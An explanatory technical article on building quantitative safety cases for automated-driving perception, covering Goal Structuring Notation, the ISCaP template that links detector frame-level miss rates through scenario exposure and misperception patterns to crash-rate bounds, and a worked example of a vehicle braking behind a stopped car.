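# Building a safety case for automated-driving perception from the bottom up: template, leaf evidence and the resulting hazard rate

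## What is a safety case, and what does building one from the bottom up mean?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is a type of assurance case, a broader category that also covers properties such as security and reliability. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, traces the practice to nuclear power, offshore oil and the process industries. Early safety cases in those industries were narratives in which engineers described the plant and how they had dealt with its hazards. As computers took over more of the control, explicit step-by-step arguments, often drawn as diagrams, replaced the narratives. In a longer report, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), Rushby notes that standards and guidelines essentially specify only the evidence a developer must produce.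 A safety case also requires the developer to write an argument for why that evidence is enough.

### The perception chain

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. These conditions make up its operational design domain, which can be narrow. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, assumes clear summer days in a small German city for its worked example, so none of its calculations apply to snow or night.

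The system processes information in a chain of steps. A sensor measures the surroundings; a lidar, for instance, fires laser pulses and records the echoes as a cloud of points. An object detector takes one such snapshot, called a frame, and puts labelled boxes around objects such as cars and cyclists. A tracker joins the boxes from successive frames into trajectories and predicts where each road user will soon be. A planner uses these trajectories to determine whether to brake, steer or carry on.

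The detector is the hard part to argue about. Nobody can write a full specification of what a car looks like from every angle and in every light, so developers train a neural network on examples. For conventional control software, an engineer can sometimes put a proof at the bottom of the safety case. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, produce such evidence largely automatically for systems that include an unscrewing robot and the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle. A trained detector has no comparable specification to check a proof against, so the evidence for it comes mostly from testing, in which developers run it on labelled frames and count the errors.

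But errors differ greatly in their consequences. A missed detection is a frame in which the detector fails to report an object that is present. One missed detection is usually harmless, because the tracker fills the gap with its own prediction and the detector normally finds the object again in the next frame. After enough consecutive misses, however, the tracker drops the object, the planner treats the road as empty, and the vehicle may stop braking or even accelerate. Similarly, a detector can miss a traffic light or stop sign in some frames as long as it finds it soon enough, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out in a report that the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl. One system they cite found every red light in its test data within 1.6 seconds, at a distance of at least 80 metres.

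A plain error count can mislead because it ignores when the errors occur. Two detectors that each miss five frames in a hundred get the same score, but one that misses the same dark van for five consecutive frames is more worrying than one whose misses are scattered at random.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Most of the safety cases discussed here use Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing arguments that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community organisation, maintains its definition, currently the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A goal is a claim, and a solution is a reference to a piece of evidence. The author may insert a strategy between a goal and the smaller goals beneath it to explain how they together support it.

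A small argument from the standard, cut down here to three nodes, starts with the goal that the system meets its failure-rate requirement for a certain hazard. The goal below it is that the hazardous failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure in 100,000 hours. The bottom node is a solution, the conclusions of a fault tree analysis (a study that works backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could produce it). The second goal is a leaf claim because evidence supports it directly, with no further claims below it.

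The full example in the standard also includes a second leaf claim, that the analysts followed a company standard, and a strategy node to explain that the argument covers both the product and the process of analysing it. A context node points to the requirement specification, which readers need in order to know what "meets its requirement" means. An author can also attach an assumption, a statement deliberately left unsupported, such as that the analysts have found every credible hazard. Assumptions deserve suspicion because everything beneath the node they are attached to depends on them.

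Large arguments need to be divided into modules, which are self-contained pieces of argument. An "away" node in one module repeats a claim or a piece of evidence from another and names the module it comes from, so the team responsible for a detector can rely on a claim about the vehicle without reproducing the vehicle team's reasoning. SCSC also defines templates, which are reusable arguments with blanks to fill in for each case.

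An argument set out this way can still be false. The standard states explicitly that the notation only documents what an author asserts, so that a reader can see and challenge it.

### Crash claims and detector scores

The top-level claims in an automated vehicle's safety case are about crashes, but the detector test metrics at the bottom are defined without reference to crashes or the vehicle. Recall is the share of objects present that the detector reports. Precision is the share of its reports that correspond to real objects. Average precision combines the two into a single score across the detector's possible confidence thresholds.

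Salay and colleagues illustrate the gap with two sample claims from the Adelard report. The vehicle-level claim is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The component-level claim is that YOLOv3, a camera-based object detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them.

Neither the 89 nor the 87% can support a strong conclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues call their sample claims "rather speculative". The 89 relates to an example record of 110 disengagements, when a human driver took over, in 1.4 million miles. A footnote gives the crash rate for conventional vehicles in the USA as about 2 per million miles, but a disengagement is not a crash. The 87% was originally a recall figure, which strictly counts traffic lights rather than images.

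Better numbers would not close the gap. Suppose a vehicle meets one traffic light per mile and takes a single picture of each. If the detector fails on 13% of the pictures, it overlooks 130,000 lights in a million miles, more than 1,400 times the crash figure. Most of those misses would not be crashes, because a real camera takes many pictures of each light, some of the lights are green, and often nothing is coming the other way. But the argument has to include an estimate for each of these factors, and the template had no worked-out place for them. The Adelard team knew this and sketched a hierarchy of models that would connect the layers. They described comparing and combining the metrics as a key challenge.

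Other early templates stop at about the same place. The top goal of *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) is that the remaining risk from shortcomings in object detection is acceptable. The paper then divides the argument by the causes of those shortcomings, such as training data that do not match the real environment. It uses placeholder letters for the distance, accuracy and error rates that the detector must achieve. Their values have to come from a system-level argument, which the paper does not cover.

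Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020), in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, examine the component in more detail. The main claim in their argument is that the trained model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context. They support it with confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust the data and the model. The data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and the model should be robust as well as good on average. For example, if earlier systems failed on pedestrians pushing bicycles, the developers must show that the training set contains enough of them. Picardi and colleagues also say that the claim should not be about raw performance, and that the requirements must reflect what the component contributes to the safety of the whole system. They take the system requirements as given and do not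 cover how to derive them.

That is a reasonable boundary if another team supplies the requirements. Salay and colleagues found little sign of a general method for supplying them. They credit Vaicenavicius and colleagues with a formal treatment in 2020, but only for a simple, idealised driving scenario. At the vehicle level, the published framework from the company Aurora goes no further than claims such as "The systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design", which do not imply an error rate.

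The proposed Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template for a module that sits between the vehicle's safety argument and the detector's. Its claims are upper limits on probabilities.

### Deduction inside, data at the leaves

The reasoning inside that module follows Rushby's proposal to confine inductive steps to the leaves, where evidence directly supports a claim, and to make every step above them deductive. A step is deductive if the truth of the premises guarantees the conclusion, and inductive if the premises only make the conclusion likely. Generalising from a test set to the open road is inductive and cannot be made deductive.

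At a leaf, the assessor weighs the evidence by comparing how probable it would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Rushby illustrates this with an exercise meant to train judgement, using inputs he says he made up. A correct system passes its tests with probability 98.5%, but an incorrect one also passes with probability 33%, so passing is fairly weak evidence of correctness. One measure of evidential weight, the difference between the two probabilities divided by their sum, is about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best possible. If the assessors first check that the specification is testable, an incorrect system passes only 13% of the time and the measure rises to 0.76. Once the weight passes some agreed threshold, the assessor accepts the leaf claim as settled and uses it as a premise.

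Rushby gives two reasons for insisting on deduction everywhere else. First, safety cases are too large for anyone to take in whole, so reviewers must be able to check one step at a time, and deductive steps allow that. An inductive step has an acknowledged gap. If the gap is negligible, the author could have called the step deductive. If something elsewhere in the case fills the gap, the reviewer cannot judge the step alone. Second, nobody can say how big the gap is, because an author who knows which premise is missing should add it, and an author who doesn't know has nothing to measure.

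The second reason seems slightly overstated, since engineers often have a rough sense of how far they can trust an incomplete argument. But it is convincing when the output is a number, because a gap of unknown size in the calculation makes the result meaningless.

Rushby acknowledges that strictly deductive steps may be very hard to write, but argues that assurance is hard and that loosening the logic only seems to make it easier. Authors can also choose their intermediate claims, as mathematicians choose lemmas, so that the steps follow deductively. Still, he speculates that the approach will suit cases about software correctness better than cases about a system property such as safety, which is the kind an automated vehicle needs. He still demanded sound logic in later work, where *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists logical soundness as the first of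 four perspectives for judging confidence in a case.

Salay and colleagues address this difficulty by making the deductive steps arithmetic. A sensitive scenario is a stretch of driving in which a wrong action by the vehicle would end in a crash. To use invented figures, if such a scenario arises at most once per 100 kilometres, and the detector fails badly enough to cause the wrong action in at most one such scenario in 1,000, then this cause produces at most one crash per 100,000 kilometres. That step uses no data, so a reader can doubt the conclusion only by doubting one of the two premises.

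### One inequality, read in two directions

The claim holds if γ ≥ *e* × *m*, where *e* is the limit on how often the scenario arises, *m* is the limit on how often the detector fails in it, and γ is the limit on crashes in the top claim. Salay and colleagues point out that γ in this kind of argument has two possible readings.

From the top down, γ is a target. If the vehicle team allows one crash per million kilometres from this cause, and the scenario arises once per 100 kilometres, the detector may fail in at most one scenario in 10,000, and its developers must meet that limit. Where there are several scenarios, they share the target, so allowing more risk in one leaves less for the others.

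Working from the bottom up, the developers estimate γ. They measure or source a value for each leaf claim, and the same inequality gives the smallest γ that the evidence supports. With a measured limit of one failure in 1,000 scenarios, γ is one crash per 100,000 kilometres, ten times the target. The safety case therefore fails, but the vehicle may still meet the target, because each input is an upper limit. If both inputs are twice as high as they need to be, their product is four times too high. The developers may repair the case with a better detector or simply with more test data.

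Even before anyone has agreed on a target, the bottom-up reading shows which scenarios and conditions contribute most to the total. It suits machine learning in particular because developers retrain detectors often and need only repeat the tests on each new version and recompute the limits above. The weakness is that the estimate covers only what is in the argument, so a scenario that nobody analysed adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is.

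"Bottom-up" also has an older meaning in the field. In SCSC, it means constructing the argument by starting from existing test reports, asking what claim each could support, and working upwards until the pieces connect to a known top goal. The standard recommends this only to experienced authors and warns them against bending evidence to fit claims it does not directly bear on. In ISCaP, the template fixes the structure of the argument in advance, and only the values pass upwards. This leaves much less freedom to build the argument around convenient evidence, but authors may still be tempted to choose convenient values.

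Salay and colleagues apply the method to an ordinary situation in which an automated vehicle must brake to a halt behind a stopped car. If the detector misses the car in enough frames, the tracker loses it and the vehicle interrupts its braking. By the time the detector picks the car up again, the vehicle may be too close to stop.

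## What does the reusable template claim, and how are its bounds linked?

Engineers fill in the ISCaP template starting from a perception component, the vehicle it belongs to and a list of dangerous situations. This produces a tree of claims, where a formula at each branching links the limit in the upper claim to the limits in the claims below it.

### The top claim

Salay and colleagues treat driving as an endless sequence of states. A state is a snapshot of everything relevant about the vehicle and its surroundings, taken once per detector frame. The top claim is that a state picked at random from the vehicle's operation has at most a probability γ_C of being a crash that the detector's errors caused:

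P(crash caused by misperception) ≤ γ_C

Each state corresponds to one frame, so γ_C is a limit per frame and must be very small. At ten frames per second, a limit of one in a billion allows about one crash in 28,000 hours of driving.

The claim depends on the assumption that every other component works as designed, so a crash caused by failed brakes belongs elsewhere in the vehicle's safety case. A tracker that drops an object after the detector misses it for a set number of frames is working as designed, so a resulting crash counts against the detector. If engineers know that a camera fails at a certain rate, they can assume that rate instead, but they must then carry it through the claims below, because the camera, rather than the detector, will cause some of the crashes.

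### Splitting crashes by scenario

Nobody can test the top claim directly because it covers every crash that any detector error could cause. Salay and colleagues sort these crashes by hazardous misperception pattern (HMP), which pairs a sensitive scenario (HBSS) with a misperception pattern (MP).

For a vehicle waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, the dangerous action is to start the turn when an oncoming car is too close to stop. The scenario requires that the vehicle is waiting and that the driver of an oncoming car cannot brake in time, so it excludes left turns on an empty road. The misperception pattern consists of the error sequences that could make the vehicle start the turn. For example, the detector might miss the oncoming car for several frames, or misplace it so that it seems farther away or slower than it is. A stretch of driving fits the hazardous pattern if the scenario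 holds throughout and one of these error sequences occurs within it.

The limits for the individual hazardous patterns add up:

γ_C ≥ γ_res + γ_1 + γ_2 + …

Here γ_1 is the upper bound on the probability of a crash that fits the first hazardous pattern, γ_2 is the bound for the second, and so on. The residual, γ_res, bounds the probability of a crash that fits none of them. The formula comes from the law of total probability, by which the probability of an event is the sum of its probabilities over a set of cases, provided the cases do not overlap and leave nothing out.

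Real scenarios can overlap, as when a vehicle turns left into a street where a car has stopped just past the corner. Salay and colleagues handle this by adding a hazardous pattern for the overlap. Its scenario is a left turn with a stopped car, and its misperception pattern includes any error sequence that is dangerous in either of the two original scenarios. They then narrow the original scenarios to left turns without a stopped car and stopped cars without a left turn.

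This always works, but ten scenarios that can all coincide would need up to 1,023 separate patterns. γ_C is still a valid upper limit if hazardous patterns overlap, because adding their limits counts some crashes twice, which can make the total too high but never too low. Separating the patterns gives a tighter total and a risk budget in which each crash counts against exactly one scenario.

Gaps in coverage are more serious. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) discusses a template that splits a claim about a set into claims about its subsets. The argument is sound if the subsets together cover the set. In ISCaP they always do, because the residual is defined as whatever the hazardous patterns leave out. The argument is therefore sound, but it requires a value for γ_res, which concerns situations that nobody has analysed.

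In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reuse the template for a camera-based detector. They subtract the calculated limit for the one scenario they analysed from the user's limit for all crashes, then ask a human safety expert to review the remainder. The remainder shows only how much risk the user's limit still allows, so the expert needs other information to judge how much risk the unanalysed scenarios pose.

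### Crash rate, pattern rate and exposure

The limit for a single hazardous pattern is a product of three factors:

γ_i ≥ c_i × m_i × e_i

The exposure *e* is an upper bound on the probability that a randomly chosen state is the last in a stretch of driving that fits the scenario. The pattern rate *m* is an upper bound on the probability that such a stretch contains the misperception pattern. The crash rate *c* is an upper bound on the probability that a stretch containing the pattern ends in a crash. Setting *c* to 1 gives the simpler inequality γ ≥ *e* × *m*.

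The product follows from the chain rule of probability. The probability that scenario, pattern and crash all occur equals the probability of the scenario, times the probability of the pattern given the scenario, times the probability of a crash given both. Ignoring these conditions can understate the risk. For example, if a detector misses 1% of all cars but 5% of oncoming cars when viewed from a left-turn lane, a left-turn calculation must use the 5%.

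ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken but its functions are inadequate for the situation. An example in one of its annexes expresses a tolerable rate of harm as a product of several factors. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) faults the example for using conditional probabilities incorrectly and for omitting a sum over hazardous behaviours or scenarios. ISCaP states the conditions explicitly in each factor and sums over hazardous patterns one level higher.

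*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) similarly multiplies the frequency of a triggering condition, such as the presence of an object, by the probability that the system then behaves hazardously. Separating out the frequency is practical because a team can usually keep its exposure figures when it changes the detector. Salay and colleagues mention an exception, in which the vehicle avoids busy roads because its detector performs poorly there. A better detector could then change the vehicle's routes and therefore its exposure. According to the 2025 paper, there is no established method for adjusting values from an earlier system when they may depend on that system.

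The product covers only crashes in which the misperception pattern occurs. Salay and colleagues therefore add the claim that the pattern is necessary, meaning that the probability of a crash from misperception is zero in a stretch of driving that fits the scenario but lacks the pattern.

The necessity claim covers overlooked error sequences within a known scenario. The evidence for the residual would not reveal them, because it concerns whether the hazard analysis found all the scenarios. The sum would hold without the claim, since a crash through an unlisted error sequence would fall into the residual. If the analysts can only show that the probability of such a crash is below some small number, they can multiply that number by the exposure and add the result to γ_i.

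How broadly to define the pattern is a trade-off. A broad pattern, such as any missed detection of the oncoming car, makes necessity easier to show but includes many harmless sequences, so the pattern rate rises and most stretches that contain the pattern do not end in a crash. A narrow pattern, restricted to sequences that certainly cause a crash, has a low pattern rate and a crash rate of exactly 1, but it may leave out something dangerous. Erring on the broad side is safe. Setting *c* to 1 without evidence is also safe, because no probability can exceed 1. Doing both may make the limit too high to be useful.

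### Keeping vehicle dynamics apart from perception

Speeds, distances and the reactions of other road users define the scenario, with no reference to detector errors. The misperception pattern describes detector errors and as little else as possible. Engineers can therefore work out how many missed frames the vehicle can tolerate, which depends on its brakes, tracker and planner, separately from how often the detector misses that many, which depends on the detector and what it has to look at. Stronger brakes may change the pattern, but retraining the network changes only the error rates at the bottom of the tree, which developers can measure again on the same test data.

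*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) uses this separation to classify scenario conditions by whether they affect the harm that follows from a wrong action and whether they affect what the system's sensors and other inputs receive. An obstacle in the lane affects both. The obstacle's colour affects only the camera image, and road friction affects only the outcome of the wrong action. Analysts can ignore a condition that affects neither.

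In ISCaP, Salay and colleagues call conditions perception-only (PO) if they, like colour, make errors more or less likely without constraining how the vehicle moves.

### Splitting by perception condition

A reasonably good detector rarely produces a whole dangerous error sequence, so developers would need a great deal of data to measure the pattern rate directly. But errors are more common in some conditions than in others, and Salay and colleagues use this to split the pattern rate:

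m_i ≥ m_i1 × w_i1 + m_i2 × w_i2 + …

Here m_i1 limits the pattern rate under the first perception condition, and w_i1 limits the share of the scenario's occurrences in which that condition holds. This applies the law of total probability again, within one scenario. One condition is always the nominal one, which holds when none of the others does.

The shares have to hold within the scenario. A general figure will probably do for poor light during left turns, because left turns are about as likely to happen in poor light as other driving. It will not do for poor visibility on slippery roads, because rain causes both, so visibility is likely to be poor more often on slippery roads than on roads in general.

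For the listed conditions, an upper limit on the share is enough. The nominal share is 1 minus the other shares, so its upper limit depends on their lower limits. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it rains during between 10% and 14% of left turns. The weight for rain is then 14%, but the weight for dry weather has to be 90% rather than 86%, because the true dry share may be as high as 90%. The two weights add up to 104% because the exact share is unknown. Without a lower limit for rain, the weight for dry weather would have to be 100%.

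Overlaps are also more harmful here than in the sum over scenarios. If it rains during 20% of left turns, the scene is crowded in 10%, and both occur in 5%, the nominal share is 75%. Subtracting 20% and 10% from 1 gives 70%, which is too low, and the resulting limit on the pattern rate may be too low as well. The safety case must therefore define conditions that exclude each other, such as rain only, crowding only, and both.

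Another weakness of the nominal condition is that it includes every difficulty nobody thought to list. Salay and colleagues acknowledge this and leave separating the ordinary cases from the unlisted difficult ones to future work.

### From single frames to error sequences

The pattern rate under one condition is still about sequences, but a detector works on single frames. The last step connects the two:

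m_ij ≥ F_ij(p_ij)

Here p_ij limits the rate of a frame-level error (fMP) in scenario *i* under condition *j*, and F_ij is the linking expression. A frame-level error is a class of wrong outputs, such as all outputs that omit a vehicle within 20 metres. A misperception pattern might be this error occurring in at least 30% of frames. If a pattern involves several kinds of frame-level error, the linking expression takes a rate for each.

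An invented example shows what such an expression does. Suppose the dangerous pattern is at least two misses in three frames, and the detector misses the car in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, there are three ways to miss exactly two frames, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, and one way to miss all three, with probability 0.001. The pattern rate is therefore 2.8%. Now suppose the car's paint reflects the laser badly, so the detector either detects the car in all three frames or misses it in all three. The pattern rate rises to 10%, even though the frame-level miss rate is still 10%.

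For this reason, Salay and colleagues allow a different linking expression for each condition. They consider it reasonable to treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but not errors caused by a car's reflective surface, which stays the same throughout the approach.

The expression also must not fall as the frame-level rate rises. Otherwise an upper limit on the frame-level rate would not give an upper limit on the pattern rate. Patterns of the form "at least so many misses", like the one for the stopped car, meet this requirement when misses are independent. The pattern "exactly two misses" may not, because a very bad detector tends to miss all three frames, which makes exactly two misses less likely.

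Salvi and colleagues skip this step and use the frame-level error rate as the pattern rate, which can underestimate the pattern rate. For example, if misses are independent and the pattern is at least two misses in three frames, a frame-level rate of 60% gives a pattern rate of about 65%.

The frame-level rates are also used as test scores, which Salay and colleagues call risk-aware performance metrics. For each scenario and condition, the score is the share of relevant test frames in which the hazardous error occurs. A score for the left turn would count only errors that could make the vehicle turn too early, whereas recall would count even a missed parked car behind the vehicle. Separate scores for the same kind of error show developers in which scenarios and conditions an improvement would reduce the risk.

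### Theorems and leaf claims

The first three formulas are theorems of probability, so a reviewer only has to check that the authors applied them correctly. The evidence goes into six kinds of leaf claim:

| Leaf claim | Statement | Where the evidence belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | P(crash from misperception outside all hazardous patterns) ≤ γ_res | Vehicle's safety case |
| Necessity | P(crash from misperception, given the scenario without the pattern) = 0 | ISCaP module |
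| Crash rate | P(crash, given the scenario and the pattern) ≤ *c* | ISCaP module |
| Exposure | P(scenario) ≤ *e* | Vehicle's safety case |
| Condition share | P(condition, given the scenario) lies between a lower and an upper limit | ISCaP module |
| Frame-level error rate | P(error in a frame, given the scenario and the condition) ≤ *p* | Detector's own safety case |

The linking expression fits neither category because it is a theorem only if its assumptions about how errors follow one another are true, and those are assumptions about the world. Salay and colleagues put the expression in a context node, which has no evidence beneath it. Some of the uncertainty that Rushby wants confined to the leaves is therefore in the middle of the argument, where a reviewer could easily mistake it for background. Safety-case writers could fix this by turning the assumptions into claims with their own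 evidence.

### Several levels of severity

So far, the argument has not distinguished crashes by severity. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems, defines four severity classes, from S0 to S3. Salay and colleagues account for such levels by making one copy of the whole argument for each. Scenarios, patterns and limits can then differ between copies, while entries that do not depend on severity stay the same.

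In the left-turn scenario, a faster oncoming car makes the crash worse, so the copy for severe crashes has a higher speed in its scenario definition. Its pattern may also include fewer missed detections, because the car arrives sooner and fewer misses are enough to cause a crash. If the dangerous error is a wrong speed reading from a radar, the pattern can stay the same at every severity level.

It can also take many errors to cause a crash. Czarnecki and Kuwajima analyse a vehicle that brakes gently from 15 metres per second (54 km/h) behind a stationary car, dividing the manoeuvre into 150 steps of a tenth of a second. A crash is possible only if braking is interrupted for at least 19 steps in total. From 36 steps, the crash may be of class S3, which for this type of collision they equate with an impact above 10.3 metres per second.

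These patterns are nested, since any sequence with 36 interrupted steps also has at least 19. A severe crash therefore counts against both the limit for all crashes and the limit for S3 crashes, so adding the two limits would be a mistake.

### The four-level template of 2023

Czarnecki and Kuwajima, who both worked on ISCaP, extend the scheme from its single module to the levels around it and to components other than perception.

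At the top, the vehicle module limits the rate of all crashes that result from the vehicle's own behaviour. It splits this limit over sensitive scenarios and a residual, as in ISCaP, and then factors each scenario's part by the chain rule. The middle factor is now the rate of a hazardous behaviour pattern, something the vehicle does, such as interrupting its braking for too long. The cause could lie in the braking system, the power supply or the automated driving system, so each gets a share of the permitted rate.

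The system module for the automated driving system divides its share further, among the object detector and the other components. The integration module for the detector, which is the closest to the original ISCaP, replaces the hazardous behaviour with a pattern of detector errors and divides the permitted rate over perception conditions. The component module then has to show that the detector stays within its limit in each scenario and condition. The lowest claims in the integration module are still about error patterns over several frames. No explicit expression links single frames to these patterns, so component testing also has to establish that link.

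The extra levels also split the necessity claim in two. Analysts first show that no crash happens in the scenario without the hazardous behaviour, which depends on the physics of the vehicle and the road. They then show that the detector cannot cause that behaviour without the error pattern, which depends on the software. To do this, they work backwards to find which inputs would make the planner interrupt its braking, and then which inputs would make the tracker produce those. When the exact answer is too complicated to write down, they use a broader pattern that contains it. In their model, a tracker may hide some of the detector's misses but never adds any, so missed detections can interrupt the braking for at least 19 steps only if there are at least 19 of them.

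The template treats the failures of different components as mutually exclusive. When any one failure is enough to cause the hazard, adding their rates is safe because it at worst counts some cases twice. But the sum does not reflect any reduction in risk from redundancy. Suppose a vehicle brakes if either its camera or its lidar reports an obstacle, and each misses the obstacle in one approach in 1,000. Both miss it in one approach in a million if the misses are independent, but in one in 1,000 if fog always blinds both at once. The separate miss rates are the same in either case, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima require an explicit model of simultaneous failures wherever the safety target depends on redundancy.

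Two errors that are each tolerable alone can also be dangerous together. A vehicle that slightly underestimates its own speed brakes too gently, which leaves less room for missed detections. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore calculate the tolerable number of misses for the largest speed error that still counts as normal, and treat any larger speed error as itself a failure. If the two kinds of error are independent and rare, the probability of hazardous braking is roughly the sum of their probabilities.

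The template also assumes that the vehicle stays inside its operational design domain. A vehicle designed for clear weather may still run into a snow shower, and it has to recognise the situation and respond safely, for example by switching to a fallback. A complete safety case would need scenarios for this too. It would also need units for scenario frequencies, which the template gives as probabilities without specifying what counts as one trial. In practice, Czarnecki and Kuwajima would count events, such as approaches to a stopped car, per hour or per kilometre. For conditions that can last indefinitely, such as following another vehicle, they would use a percentage of driving time or distance. ISCaP handles only scenarios that can be counted as events.

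A more basic restriction is that the backward analysis needs a human-readable interface between the detector and the tracker, so that "missed detection" has a definite meaning. In systems that consist mainly of neural networks, the parts may exchange internal numerical representations with no such meaning, and engineers cannot easily set limits on errors in them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima state that their method of deriving error patterns does not apply to those systems.

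## How is the template filled in for a stopped car ahead?

Engineers can fill in much of the template before they test any detector, because the scenario and the misperception pattern depend on the vehicle's brakes, driving policy and tracker. Salay and colleagues work out both for a vehicle approaching a stopped car. Only then do they use the miss rate of their detector, PointPillars, a neural network that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in lidar point clouds.

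### The scenario

The vehicle has a top speed of 11.11 m/s (40 km/h) and accelerates at up to 3.02 m/s². It brakes at 2.01 m/s² for comfort and at 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. The detector processes ten frames a second.

Under the driving policy, the vehicle should detect a stopped car early enough to brake comfortably and halt 4 metres behind it. A vehicle that brakes steadily from speed *v* at a rate *a* covers *v*²/2*a* before it stops. The scenario therefore begins when the stopped car is this many metres ahead:

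x = v² / (2 × 2.01) + 4

At top speed this is 34.7 metres, and the vehicle takes 5.5 seconds to stop. At 5 m/s the figures are 10.2 metres and 2.5 seconds.

If the vehicle stops braking for a while, it ends up closer to the stopped car and moving faster than planned. It can make up for this by braking harder afterwards, but only while the remaining distance is at least v² / (2 × 2.86), the shortest distance in which it can stop from speed v. The dangerous action in this scenario is an interruption of braking long enough to bring the distance below this limit, which makes a crash unavoidable.

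### The frame error

The frame-level error is missing the car directly ahead. It occurs when a real vehicle is ahead, with nothing between it and the automated vehicle, and none of the detector's boxes matches it well enough to count as a correct detection. A box that is clearly in the wrong place therefore counts as a miss.

Errors about objects other than the car ahead do not count. Salay and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outputs for the same lidar frame, one with a box on the car ahead and one without. Only the output without the box contains the error, regardless of how well the detector did on nearby pedestrians and parked cars. They also assume that whenever the detector finds the car ahead, it reports the car's position and speed correctly.

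### From 0.48 seconds to 14 misses

The next step is to find the shortest interruption that can cause a crash. Salay and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the vehicle accelerates at 3.02 m/s² while the planner treats the road as empty. They conclude from physical analysis and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car.

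School kinematics is enough to check this. At 19.65 metres from the car, the vehicle is 15.65 metres from its planned stopping point, so its speed is √(2 × 2.01 × 15.65), or about 7.9 m/s. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds, it is travelling at 9.4 m/s and has covered another 4.2 metres. That leaves about 15.5 metres, and an emergency stop from that speed takes about 15.4 metres. The vehicle stops roughly 10 centimetres from the car, so this interruption does not cause a crash.

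The 19.65 metres is probably the distance the vehicle has driven since it began to brake, which puts it 15.05 metres from the car. Its speed rises from 6.67 to 8.12 m/s during the interruption, leaving 11.51 metres when it needs 11.52. Solving the same equations for the worst starting point gives the same location and a duration of 0.48 seconds, so the published duration is right and only the description of the location seems to be wrong. The error is harmless, because an interruption that began 19.65 metres from the car would become dangerous after 0.49 seconds.

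At ten frames a second, braking can safely be interrupted for at most four frames (0.4 seconds). The tracker keeps tracking a car through nine consecutive missed detections, so the detector must miss at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames to cause a dangerous interruption. This assumes that braking continues through the ninth miss and stops at the tenth. If the tracker dropped the car at the ninth miss, 13 misses would be enough.

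The misperception pattern is at least 14 misses during the approach, not necessarily consecutive. Scattered misses can also be dangerous, but it takes more of them because the tracker can bridge up to nine misses after each detection. For example, nine misses, one detection and nine more misses fit the pattern, with 18 misses in total, but don't interrupt the braking. An approach that fits the pattern therefore doesn't always end in a crash, but Salay and colleagues cautiously set the crash rate to 1.

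The same physics determines the length of the approach. Comfortable braking from top speed takes 5.53 seconds, or 55 complete frames, and slower approaches take fewer. The detector must therefore miss the car in about a quarter of the frames of the longest approach before a crash becomes possible. Because the frame count is used as an upper limit, rounding up to 56 would have been slightly safer.

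### How much the 14 depends on the vehicle

The same formulas show what happens to the 14 when one assumption changes:

| Change | Shortest dangerous interruption | Misses needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 s | 14 |
| The vehicle holds its speed during the interruption and does not accelerate | 1.09 s | 20 |
| Emergency braking is 8 m/s² | 0.93 s | 19 |
| The tracker has no track of the car when the scenario begins | 0.48 s | 5 |

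The acceleration and braking assumptions are both cautious. Few planners would accelerate as hard as possible the moment a track disappears, and 2.86 m/s² is gentle for an emergency stop.

The last row is a gap in the argument, because a tracker can only bridge misses for a car it has already found. If the vehicle comes round a corner at 24 km/h with a stopped car 15 metres ahead, and the detector misses that car in the first five frames, the vehicle can no longer stop in time. On a straight road at 40 km/h, the vehicle's top speed, 12 misses at the start also leave it unable to stop in time. Both figures are below 14, so the necessity claim (no crash without the pattern) is false for these approaches.

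Under the driving policy, the vehicle should detect the car in time, but the formal definition of the scenario includes only distance and speed. Safety engineers could fix this by restricting the scenario to cars already being tracked and giving cars that appear late their own scenario and pattern.

### Injecting faulty behaviour into a simple model

Czarnecki and Kuwajima developed this kind of derivation into a general method called MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors). SOTIF stands for safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448. The analysts first inject faulty behaviour into a simple model of the vehicle to find how much the vehicle can tolerate. They then work backward through the software to find which detector errors could cause that much faulty behaviour.

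The model represents the vehicle only by its position and speed, v, and the stopped car as a fixed point. At every moment, the driving policy calculates the braking needed to halt 5 metres behind the car, v² / (2 × (distance − 5)). If this is below the comfortable level, the vehicle may accelerate up to its top speed. Otherwise it brakes as hard as the formula requires, up to its maximum braking. A switch can override these rules in any tenth of a second and make the vehicle accelerate, or hold its top speed if it has already reached that speed.

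In the example, the car approaches at 15 m/s, with comfortable braking of 1 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s². The switch can be on or off in each of the 150 steps, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible sequences, too many to try one by one.

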